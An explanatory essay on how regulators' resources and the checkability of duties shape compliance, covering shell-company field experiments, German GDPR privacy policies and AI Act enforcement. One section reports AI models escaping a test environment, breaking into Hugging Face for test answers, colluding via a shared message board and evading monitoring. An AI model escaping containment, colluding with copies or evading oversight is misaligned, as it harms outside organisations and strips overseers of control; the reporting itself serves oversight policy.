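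Budgets also do not show how a regulator uses the money. Britain and the United States spent similar amounts on securities regulation, but American regulators imposed more public sanctions while the British put more effort into other kinds of supervision. Jackson and Roe considered counting sanctions instead, but many countries had no figures, and the totals would have been as hard to interpret as the fines discussed earlier.

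### Undercover customers

This evidence all comes from markets and regulators, and doesn't show firms deciding whether to obey the law. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013) came much closer by posing as customers in their *Global Shell Games* project, described in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*.

The rule they tested, an international standard from the Financial Action Task Force, requires that the authorities be able to trace a shell company to its real owner. A shell company has no real business of its own, but it can hold a bank account, which makes it useful for hiding money. Whether the authorities can trace the owner usually depends on whether the agent who sells the company asks for proof of identity.

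In 2010 and 2011 the researchers emailed nearly 3,800 such agents in more than 170 jurisdictions, posing as consultants who wanted a company for reasons such as limiting liability and keeping their affairs confidential. They invented 21 consultants with common names from different countries and varied the customers' apparent risk at random. Each email asked the price and which identity documents the agent needed. If a reply did not mention documents, they asked again. They approached each agent twice, at least three months apart, so the agents would not notice the experiment.

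Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared that round with a repeat about ten years later.

| Outcome (share of approaches) | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Required identity documents, uncertified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Required no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

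Among the agents who replied in the first round, 22% were willing to sell a company without any identification. On average, a customer would have to approach more than 25 agents in tax havens before receiving such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The United States did especially badly, even though its government had done much to spread the rule abroad. Most American agents never answered, but in 274 of the 660 replies, more than 40%, the agent offered a company without requiring identification.

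Rich countries generally have better-funded regulators, so this fits poorly with Jackson and Roe. The most likely explanation is outside pressure. From about 2000, big economies and international bodies pressed small offshore centres to tighten their laws much harder than they pressed one another. Findley and colleagues scored the relevant laws of 61 jurisdictions and found that by 2010 many offshore centres had stricter rules on paper than the rich countries that had criticised them. Places with stricter laws tended to have more compliant agents, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. Among the important jurisdictions, the United States fell furthest short of its own rules.

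The random variation between emails also showed that agents took little account of how risky a customer looked, although the system relies on them to take more care with suspicious ones. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary from the American Journal of Political Science, reports that agents were less likely to comply when the customer offered to pay a premium. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found that mentioning international law did affect agents in tax havens, which fits the idea that havens have learned to take such rules seriously.

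In the decade between the rounds, countries passed stricter laws on company ownership, but compliance did not improve. It may have got slightly worse, although the second round covered a larger and somewhat different group of agents. The main reform was the public register of owners, where people must declare who controls a company. Nobody checked the declarations, and Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Such a register adds a legal duty but no capacity to verify what people declare. The experiment could not have detected any benefit from it, since it tested only whether agents asked for documents.

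One weakness of the method is that the comparison of places counts silence as compliance, because the customer did not get a company. Most agents did not reply, and some may have ignored the email because it looked suspicious or because they never deal with foreigners. An agent might also have asked for a passport later, before completing the sale. Still, the researchers saw firms respond to a request that the rules cover, which none of the stock-market studies did.

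### What carries over to AI

Insider trading and bad accounts harm investors, who react by paying less for shares or trading less. When a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may never find out, and no price moves. The share prices of listed AI companies depend on so much else that a national regulator's decisions about chatbot notices would hardly affect them. If the AI Act makes hiring fairer in Italy than in Greece, economists will not see the difference in any figure already published daily.

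Finance regulators also start with more information. Banks need a licence, listed companies publish audited accounts, and the regulator knows who they are. There is no comparable list of all the businesses that use an AI system to answer customers or sort job applications. In this respect, most firms that use AI resemble the company-formation agents, which many countries do not regulate and which Findley and colleagues had to find through Google searches. Their result, the least reassuring in this literature, may therefore be the most relevant to AI.

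The undercover method could improve the comparison of customer-service chatbots suggested earlier. Researchers could pose as different kinds of customer with each chatbot and repeat the test after the first fine, to see whether a first case affects AI firms as it seems to have affected share traders. The method would reveal little about duties that firms meet internally. Firms might also learn less from another firm's fine in an AI case than traders learn from a prosecution for insider trading, because a trader knows what the ban forbids, while a software company may not be sure that its own risk assessment resembles the one that led to the fine.

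If states published the figures, researchers could easily adapt Jackson and Roe's measure by comparing the number of people who work on AI in each market surveillance authority per million inhabitants. Many EU states have given AI to a telecoms regulator, whose total headcount would be a poor measure of its AI staffing. Jackson and Roe had a similar problem because several countries in their study had one agency for banking, insurance and securities, and they had to estimate how many of its staff worked on securities.

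The accounting studies suggest that if a state creates a working authority in the same month that the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, nobody will be able to tell whether firms are responding to the duties or to the authority. The uneven start described earlier helps, because researchers can compare firms under the same duties with and without a supervisor, as long as they allow for the early states being mostly small.

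Bhattacharya and Daouk found that some unenforced bans on insider trading did harm. Whether an unenforced AI law could do the same depends on the duty it imposes. Their argument doesn't apply to technical documentation, because a company can't protect itself against rivals that keep poor documentation by doing the same. It might apply to safety testing, if companies that test carefully lose customers to ones that release early. A law that only the careful companies obey would then put them further behind than no law would, provided that the others responded by testing less. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

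The finance findings should hold best where finance and AI overlap, as when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Italy has left such uses to its financial regulators, which have supervised banks for years, while an Italian employer that uses a similar program to sort job applicants will answer to an authority that is new to the task.

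## Does a better-funded regulator get more compliance?

Jackson and Roe linked regulators' resources to the size of stock markets, not to the conduct of individual firms. German data protection law allows a closer look because all German firms come under the same GDPR, in the same language, but each of the 16 states funds its own data protection authority, some far more generously than others. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, used these differences to test whether firms comply more when their regulator has more money. They concluded that firms do, at least for a duty that is hard to check. But the measured effect is very small, and there are good reasons to doubt that money caused it.

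### An easy duty and a hard one

The GDPR requires firms that handle personal data to tell people what they do with it, which most firms do in a privacy policy on their website. Articles 13 and 14 list what the firm has to disclose, such as its contact details, its legal basis for using the data and how long it will keep them. Under Article 12, the firm must explain this in "clear and plain language".

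Officials can check the first duty against a list, but they have little to guide them on the second. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026), a later chapter by the same three researchers, describes this lack of guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, a former EU advisory body on data protection, suggested that firms test how readable their policies are, but it did not choose a test or set a pass mark. The EU's Court of Justice has not done so either. A regulator that wants to punish a firm for a hard-to-read policy therefore has to argue its case without an established standard.

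### The inspection model

Ganglmair and colleagues model this as a game between one firm and one regulator, who choose at the same time. The firm decides whether to meet both duties, one or neither, and the regulator decides which duties to inspect. An unchallenged policy is worth *v* to the firm, and each duty costs *k* to meet. A regulator that inspects a skipped duty detects the breach with probability *d* for disclosure and *r* for readability, where *d* is higher than *r*. A firm that is caught gets nothing. Inspections are free, but a poorly funded regulator can inspect only one duty per policy, while a well-funded one can inspect both.

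Suppose *v* is 100, *k* is 30, *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.6. The firm's average payoffs are then:

| The firm meets | Regulator inspects disclosure | Regulator inspects readability | Regulator inspects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither duty | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Disclosure only | 70 | 28 | 28 |
| Readability only | 7 | 70 | 7 |
| Both duties | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A firm that only discloses, for example, has spent 30 and has 70 left to lose. If the regulator inspects readability, the firm escapes four times in ten, so its average payoff is 28.

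The well-funded regulator always inspects both duties, because a second free inspection can only help it. The firm therefore complies fully, since its payoff in the last column is 40 for meeting both duties and 28 for the next best choice, disclosure alone.

The poorly funded regulator gets only partial compliance. If it always inspected disclosure, every firm would disclose, ignore readability and earn 70. The regulator would then catch nobody and would do better to inspect readability, at which point firms would switch too. In the only stable outcome, the regulator chooses at random, inspecting disclosure with probability *r* / (*d* + *r*), which is 0.4 here, and readability otherwise. A firm that only discloses then earns 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 28 = 44.8, and a firm that only meets the readability duty earns 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 70 = 44.8. Both beat the 40 from full compliance, so the firm meets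 just one duty, choosing disclosure 60% of the time and readability 40%.

The regulator with less money therefore inspects the harder duty more often, probably the opposite of what most overstretched officials do. It also challenges 36% of policies, while the well-funded regulator challenges none because every firm complies. A count of cases would again make the less effective regulator look stricter.

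Whether money matters depends on how expensive the duties are. A regulator that can check both gets full compliance if *k* is below *v* × *r* / (1 + *r*), or 37.5 in this example. A regulator that can check only one gets it if *k* is below *v* × *d* × *r* / (*d* + *r* + *d* × *r*), or about 26.5. With the same detection chances and costs up to 50, the highest the model allows, the outcomes are:

| Cost per duty | Regulator can check one duty | Regulator can check both |
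|---|---|---|
| Below 26.5 | All firms meet both | All firms meet both |
| 26.5 to 37.5 | 60% disclose, 40% write readably | All firms meet both |
| 37.5 to 50 | 60% disclose, 40% write readably | All firms disclose, none write readably |

In the first row, extra funding for the regulator changes nothing, because firms already comply fully when duties are cheap. In the second row, it improves compliance with both duties. In the third row, it makes readability worse, because a firm that can afford only one duty will choose the one where a breach is easier to detect if it knows the regulator will check both.

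Ganglmair and colleagues predicted in 2024 that firms with better-funded regulators would write more readable policies. The same three researchers later concluded from a second model that increasing a regulator's capacity improves compliance with a duty that is easy to enforce but can reduce compliance with one that is hard to enforce (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, *Regulatory Capacity and Hard-to-Enforce Requirements*, 2025). When one duty is much easier to enforce than the other, extra capacity can even leave society worse off. The theory predicts more readable policies only if compliance costs are in the middle range, and nobody knows whether German firms' costs are in that range.

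### What German firms did

Ganglmair and colleagues collected 585,329 privacy policies from 75,683 German firms using the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. The policies date from early 2014 to mid-2021, and every firm has at least one from before and one from after 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. About 62% of the firms had fewer than ten employees, and only 2% had 250 or more.

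They measured disclosure in two ways. They used software to sort the policies' paragraphs into 50 topics, then counted how many topics each policy covered. They also counted words, giving more weight to paragraphs on topics that usually go with the information the GDPR requires.

They measured readability with two formulas. The first is the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose English original some US states use to regulate insurance contracts. It starts at 180 and subtracts the average number of words per sentence and 58.5 times the average number of syllables per word. A text with 20-word sentences and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37, close to the average policy's score. Anything below 50 counts as difficult. The German text of the GDPR scores 8.83. The second formula, a Swedish index, combines sentence length with the share of long words. They chose it because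 it agreed best with about 4,000 human judgments of which of two extracts was easier to read.

After the GDPR began to apply, firms' policies covered about 63% more topics and contained about 118% more of the weighted disclosure. These estimates compare each firm with itself and allow for differences between years. The researchers give lower figures, about 50% and 80%, because they read the log-scale estimates directly as percentages.

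Readability barely changed, with the Flesch score about 4% worse and the Swedish index about 0.4% better. In the 2026 chapter, Gambato and colleagues tried 33 formulas, and policies became harder to read on 22 and easier on seven. Ganglmair and colleagues described the result as "very sensitive" to the choice of formula when they presented the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference.

The evidence is clearer that most policies were hard to read throughout. Texas requires insurance contracts to score at least 40 on the English Flesch scale. Fewer than 30% of the German policies would have passed an equivalent test, and only a few percent would have passed the stricter one that Michigan and Massachusetts use.

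So firms did much more about the duty that officials can easily check, as the theory predicts. A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that the duty to disclose more information conflicts with the duty to write clearly. A firm that adds a legal basis, a retention period and a list of users' rights has to add legal language. It may also have to name the law, which in German is the seven-syllable *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*. Before the GDPR, policies tended to get easier to read towards the end, but afterwards their later parts became harder, perhaps because firms put much of the new material there. A firm could have tried hard to write clearly and still have a lower readability score than in 2017.

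Some firms do seem to have tried to make their policies easier to read. Policies that had been harder to read than average improved by about 2% on the Flesch score, while the more readable ones got about 10% worse. Ganglmair and colleagues argue that the firms with the less readable policies were responding to the law. Scores also tend to drift towards the average by chance, which could produce the same pattern, but they found that the gap between the two groups had stayed roughly constant over time, which is some evidence against that explanation.

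### The effect of money

In 2018 the state authorities' budgets ranged from about €5 to €44 per firm in the state, and their staff from about 0.1 to 0.7 posts per 1,000 firms. The city-states of Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg spent the most per firm. All the budgets grew between 2014 and 2021, some much faster than others.

Ganglmair and colleagues tested whether the change in firms' scores after the GDPR depended on the authority's budget in the previous year. The figures below are their estimates of how much each extra unit of resources added to that change, on a logarithmic scale where 0.01 is about 1%.

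| Extra resources | Topics | Weighted disclosure | Flesch score | Swedish index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 more per firm | 0.0006 | −0.0006 | 0.0002* | 0.00002 |
| One more post per 1,000 firms | 0.0090 | −0.0575 | 0.0219* | −0.0005 |

Only the two starred results are statistically significant, at the 10% level, the loosest that economists normally use. (On the Swedish index, a lower number means an easier text.) Funding made no detectable difference to disclosure, as we would expect from the model if nearly all firms disclose anyway. It made a detectable difference to readability on one formula but not on the other.

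The difference is too small for readers to notice. According to these estimates, the Flesch score fell by about 4.1% in a state that spent €5 per firm and by about 3.3% in one that spent €44. That gap of 0.8 percentage points is about 0.3 points on the Flesch scale, which a firm could gain by shortening its average sentence by a third of a word. Staffing looks slightly more important, but the gap between the worst-staffed and best-staffed states is equivalent to only about half a word per sentence, which readers wouldn't notice either.

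The study's summary omits a second coefficient from the same regression, which measures how readability varied with regulators' budgets before the GDPR. It is −0.0005 for each extra euro, significant at the 1% level. Adding the two coefficients gives −0.0003 for the period after the GDPR. A firm's policy therefore tended to be slightly harder to read when its regulator had more money, and the GDPR only weakened that pattern. The staff figures show the same thing. Neither coefficient is good evidence that a regulator's budget affects how clearly firms write, because something else was probably changing in the states that raised their budgets.

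The margins of error are also probably too small. Ganglmair and colleagues calculated them as if each firm were separate evidence about budgets. But every firm in Hesse has the same regulator and budget, so the evidence about budgets comes from 16 states over a few years, not from 75,000 firms. Allowing for this would normally widen the margins, and the results are already only just significant.

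The states' records don't obviously fit the theory either. In the 2026 chapter, readability fell in all 16 states. It fell most in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, almost twice as much as in Rhineland-Palatinate, where it fell least. Yet Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania is in the north-east, and authorities in the north and north-east are generally better funded than those in the south-west, where Rhineland-Palatinate is. Berlin had one of the smallest falls, as the theory would suggest, but the other two big spenders, Hamburg and Bremen, were in the middle. These rankings don't account for budget changes over time, so they don't refute the regression, but a strong effect ought to be visible in them.

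### What the budgets stand for

State parliaments set the authorities' budgets and may spend more where there are more technology companies or more complaints from residents. Firms in those states may also employ more lawyers. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes permanent differences between firms, but not differences in how they would have reacted to the GDPR under any regulator. A Berlin software company, for example, might well have reacted differently from a Saarland builder.

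Budget per firm is also an imperfect measure of a regulator's capacity. Even a small state needs a commissioner, a legal team and a website, so some of Bremen's spending per firm must reflect its small size. Most state authorities also supervise public bodies such as ministries and schools, so one with a generous budget may spend much of it supervising the police rather than companies. Bavaria is the exception. It has separate authorities for public and private bodies, and the 2026 chapter counts only the one for private bodies when it compares budgets per head.

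Article 12 is about whether people can understand a policy, but the Flesch score measures only the length of its words and sentences. A firm could raise its score by splitting sentences without making anything clearer. Software can score half a million policies, but the duty is hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove that a given score breaks the law. A regulator could make enforcement much easier without hiring anyone by announcing a minimum score, as Texas did for insurance, though some firms would then write to raise their scores rather than to be clear.

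Ganglmair and colleagues consider whether regulators don't care about readability. They reply that, if so, firms' responses would not have varied with how readable their policies already were or how much scrutiny they expected. They add that this explanation would fit the budget result only if poorly funded regulators valued readability less than well-funded ones, which they find implausible. Their reply is fair even without the budget result, which is the weakest of the three.

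Their results for regulatory attention are a little more encouraging. They reasoned that the industries where Britain's data protection authority had been most active before 2018 were also likely targets in Germany. In those industries the Flesch score fell by about 3.2%, compared with 4.5% in industries with no British cases. That gap is as large as the one between the best-staffed and worst-staffed German states. But the pattern is uneven, because the score fell most, by 4.8%, in industries with a medium level of British enforcement.

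### How many firms a regulator can reach

The effect of money may be small because no German authority comes close to the model's well-funded regulator, which inspects every policy. At 0.1 posts per 1,000 firms, each official covers 10,000 firms. An official who only read privacy policies, at five per working day, would need about nine years to read each firm's policy once. In the best-staffed state it would take a little over a year, but even that is unrealistic because officials also have to answer complaints, advise firms and go to court.

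The model can also represent a regulator that can check both duties but reaches only a fraction of firms. With the earlier numbers, it gets full compliance only if it inspects more than about 71% of firms. Between 56% and 71%, firms disclose but ignore readability, and below 56% they do neither. On these numbers, doubling the share of firms inspected from 1% to 2% would not change compliance.

German firms nevertheless disclosed far more after 2018, though they were very unlikely to be inspected. Either disclosure costs them much less than in the example, which is plausible if they copy a standard text, or they have other reasons to comply. For instance, people can sue for damages under the GDPR, and business customers may ask to see a proper policy. A standard text would also explain why regulators' budgets made no difference to disclosure, since firms in Bremen and Bavaria may well have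 used the same one.

Firms also have to notice that their regulator has money, and managers are more likely to hear about inspections than to read the state budget. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector has the capacity to act. The firm treats each period without an audit as evidence that the inspector is short of resources.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm at first thinks its regulator is equally likely to be working properly, with a 30% chance of auditing it each year, or underfunded, with a 5% chance. After three years without an audit, the firm should put the chance that the regulator is underfunded at about 71%. If parliament doubles the budget in the fourth year, the firm will not change its mind until an auditor turns up, which may take a long time if the new money goes on guidance or a backlog of complaints.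 The German study allowed one year for a budget to have an effect, which may be too short.

### Other countries

Comparing countries is harder than comparing German states. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022) published the budgets of authorities across the European Economic Area for 2020 to 2022 but warned that the authorities differ in their powers, activities and financial responsibilities. One country's authority may pay for things that another country's justice ministry covers. Dividing the budget by population, as Jackson and Roe did for securities regulators' staff, doesn't correct for this.

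The 2026 chapter cites regulators' budgets for 2013 of about €0.50 per inhabitant in Germany, €0.39 in Britain and Italy, €0.29 in Spain and €0.26 in France. Germany was about average for the EU, yet when a survey asked people who process data to compare their regulator with others, Germany's and Sweden's came out as the strictest. If that reputation is deserved, unusually high funding doesn't explain it. The German average nearly tripled over the years of the study, so the 2013 figures are a poor guide to today's budgets, and state authorities still complain in their annual reports that money is tight.

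Money also matters less if a regulator does not want to use it. Gambato and colleagues chose Germany partly because they see its authorities as free of any industrial policy, whereas critics have accused the Irish authority of stalling on complaints against the technology companies based there. A budget may be a fair guide to how much a regulator can do within Germany, but comparisons between countries also reflect how much each regulator wants to do. Lohse and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following one regulator in the United States over a long period.

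Article 52 of the GDPR requires governments to give their data protection authorities the resources "necessary" for their work, yet the authorities' spending per firm varied ninefold within Germany alone. The AI Act's requirement for adequate money and staff is no more precise, so there is little reason to expect AI regulators to be funded more evenly.

Researchers also will not be able to repeat the German comparison for most of the AI Act, because the German bill gives the lead to a single national regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They will have to compare member states, whose authorities differ in their other duties and whose firms write in different languages. Even with perfect budget figures, 27 countries would be too few to detect an effect as small as the one in Germany.

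## Which AI duties can a regulator check?

German firms responded to the GDPR by adding the information that officials could check against a list, but their privacy policies stayed hard to read. AI companies' duties vary even more in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether a chatbot tells users that it is AI, but even a developer may not know whether its model is safe.

How easily a duty can be checked affects how far compliance is likely to diverge between countries. A small authority can check a visible label about as well as a large one, and neither can reliably test an AI system's safety if no reliable test exists. A regulator's staff, skills and legal powers should matter most for duties where evidence exists but the company holds it.

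### From registers to safety claims

The main duties in AI law run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

| Duty | Evidence a regulator needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The register, and a list of what is on the market | The regulator; the list takes a search |
| Visible label | The product or its output | Anyone |
| Machine-readable mark | Fresh samples and software that detects the mark | Anyone, or the developer if the mark is hidden |
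| Training-data summary | The summary; to check its accuracy, the data itself | The public has the summary, the developer the data |
| Incident report | Logs showing that an incident happened | The developer, sometimes the victim |
| Risk assessment | The document, test results, and records of what staff did | The developer |
| Claim that a model is safe or fair | Independent tests; for fairness, data on the people affected | Developers and their customers, sometimes nobody |

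China relies most on registration. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must assess its security and file it with the authorities before launch. Sharma and colleagues rated AI systems easiest to find in China because of its registers, while registration depends on the type of system in the EU and is largely voluntary in the United States. An official can quickly look up whether a company has filed but has to search the market for those that haven't, which is easy for a popular chatbot but hard for a program that an employer uses internally.

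Labels are harder to check on deepfakes than on chatbots. An inspector can open a chatbot and see whether it displays the notice. With an unlabelled video, the inspector first has to recognise that it is fake and then find out who made it.

The AI Act also requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. Some marks are metadata, a record attached to the file that anyone can read with free tools. Others are watermarks hidden in the image or sound, which usually can be read only with the developer's detector. OpenAI uses both, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Taking a screenshot often removes the metadata, so an inspector can't conclude much from an unmarked picture found online and has to test each product by generating new images with it.

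Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act*, examined 50 of the most widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 18%. The shortfalls were not breaches because the duties did not apply yet. They now apply to every generator on sale, so repeating the study would measure compliance. The researchers also published their detection software, which a small country's authority could use as easily as a large one's.

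Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Officials can easily see whether a summary exists, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only sketchy information or none. Some of them may not be in breach, since developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. To check whether a summary is accurate, officials would need the developer's datasets and web crawler records. Website owners have a little of this evidence, because their servers log which crawlers visited.

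A risk assessment is harder still to check. Officials can ask for the document, but they need the test results behind it to judge whether it is any good, and they need to find out what staff did after a bad result to judge whether it made any difference. Which companies owe a full assessment also depends partly on what they report. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer knows how many operations the training took, but outsiders can only estimate the number.

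Claims of safety and fairness are the hardest to check. A test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Fairness is easier to measure. Suppose a hiring program puts forward 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women. An auditor would divide 21 by 30 to get an "impact ratio" of 0.7. To recalculate it, an official needs the applicants' records, which the employer or software vendor holds and which may not include their sex. Someone also has to decide whether 0.7 is fair.

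### What regulators can demand

For general-purpose models, the European Commission has strong powers to get this evidence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Article 93 lets the Commission order developers to change their conduct. The Commission's spokesman said in September that it could require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern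 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets European Commission officials evaluating a model request access to its source code, the servers it runs on and its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds). They can demand the same access as the company's own employees. They can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which a developer could otherwise use to read the test questions and train its next version to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it finds an apparent breach.

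Few people are available to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026, close to the roughly 40 reported for the AI Office's safety unit. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things such as computing power and test results.

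The AI Office's first use of the powers was to request information from companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that supervision had been very cooperative until then (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), which is probably why some accounts place the requests in September. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

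Most of the questions concerned duties that are easier to check. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked the 30-odd companies about copyright, contacting developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal inquiries. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. These steps are preliminary, and the answers are self-reported. The evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each company that received a letter, and evaluating a single advanced model would occupy several of them.

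China's authorities get their evidence earlier, because a company has to submit its assessment before launch. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets a test in which a company asks its model at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. An official can repeat this test without seeing the model's weights. However, the test uses a narrow notion of safety, much of which concerns content that the government forbids.

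California and New York rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and their main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The duties are similar enough that most companies could meet both with nearly the same documents, but the two laws have different enforcers.

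| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who pursues penalties | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Highest penalty | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
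| Power to test the model | Yes | No | No |

An emergency services office has experience responding to disasters, while a financial regulator has experience supervising reluctant companies. If both laws survive, comparing them will be useful because the same few companies will owe nearly the same duties to both agencies. So far, only California's has applied. Neither state can test models as the AI Office can, so officials will find it hard to establish whether a company followed its published framework unless an insider tells them. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It also lets the state punish materially false statements about such risks, if it can prove they were false.

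### How regulators learned of the Hugging Face break-in

Incident reports are meant to solve this problem by making companies give the regulator the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required them for general-purpose AI. A year later, the most serious case so far showed that the duty depends heavily on what companies notice and choose to disclose.

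Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking an internal cybersecurity test when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions. By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 records of what the attacker did, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Without that work or OpenAI's admission, a regulator would have known about the intrusion but not who was behind it.

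Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* draws on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. Copies of a model that were supposed to work separately turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, where they posted working ways to break out. OpenAI's monitoring system missed this, and the first sign came about two months later, when heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. After OpenAI found the board and reset it, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, which the monitoring system also missed. Some of the models had apparently recognised in their written reasoning that they were breaking the rules, but nobody picked this out among millions of records. An official with full access to the same records would have faced the same problem.

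The AI Office learned of the break-in from OpenAI. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. But Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the post.

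Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the Act's requirement that developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office. Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside this duty, because the model was unreleased and the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The answer depends largely on which model was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, notes that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. If an unreleased model does the same thing alone, it will be much harder to argue that the exemption doesn't apply. The most dangerous tests happen before release, so the exemption leaves a large gap in the duty.

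In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also gained access to outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November, four months after the break-in, the Commission, the regulator with the strongest powers, was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, as Uuk reports.

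California might not have received a report either. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the break-in fits that description.

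### A public duty in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 suggests that firms don't always meet duties that are easy to check. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias, calculating impact ratios like the one above, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023, with fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

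For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit report, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be ignoring the law.

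A duty that looks easy to verify can be hard to enforce if the facts that trigger it are hidden. An inspector can read a posted audit in minutes, but needs access to the hiring department to know whether a company that posted none was required to. The AI Act's high-risk duties will have a similar weakness, since a company can conclude that its own hiring system falls under an exception. Chatbot notices don't have this problem, because anyone who can open the chatbot knows that the duty applies.

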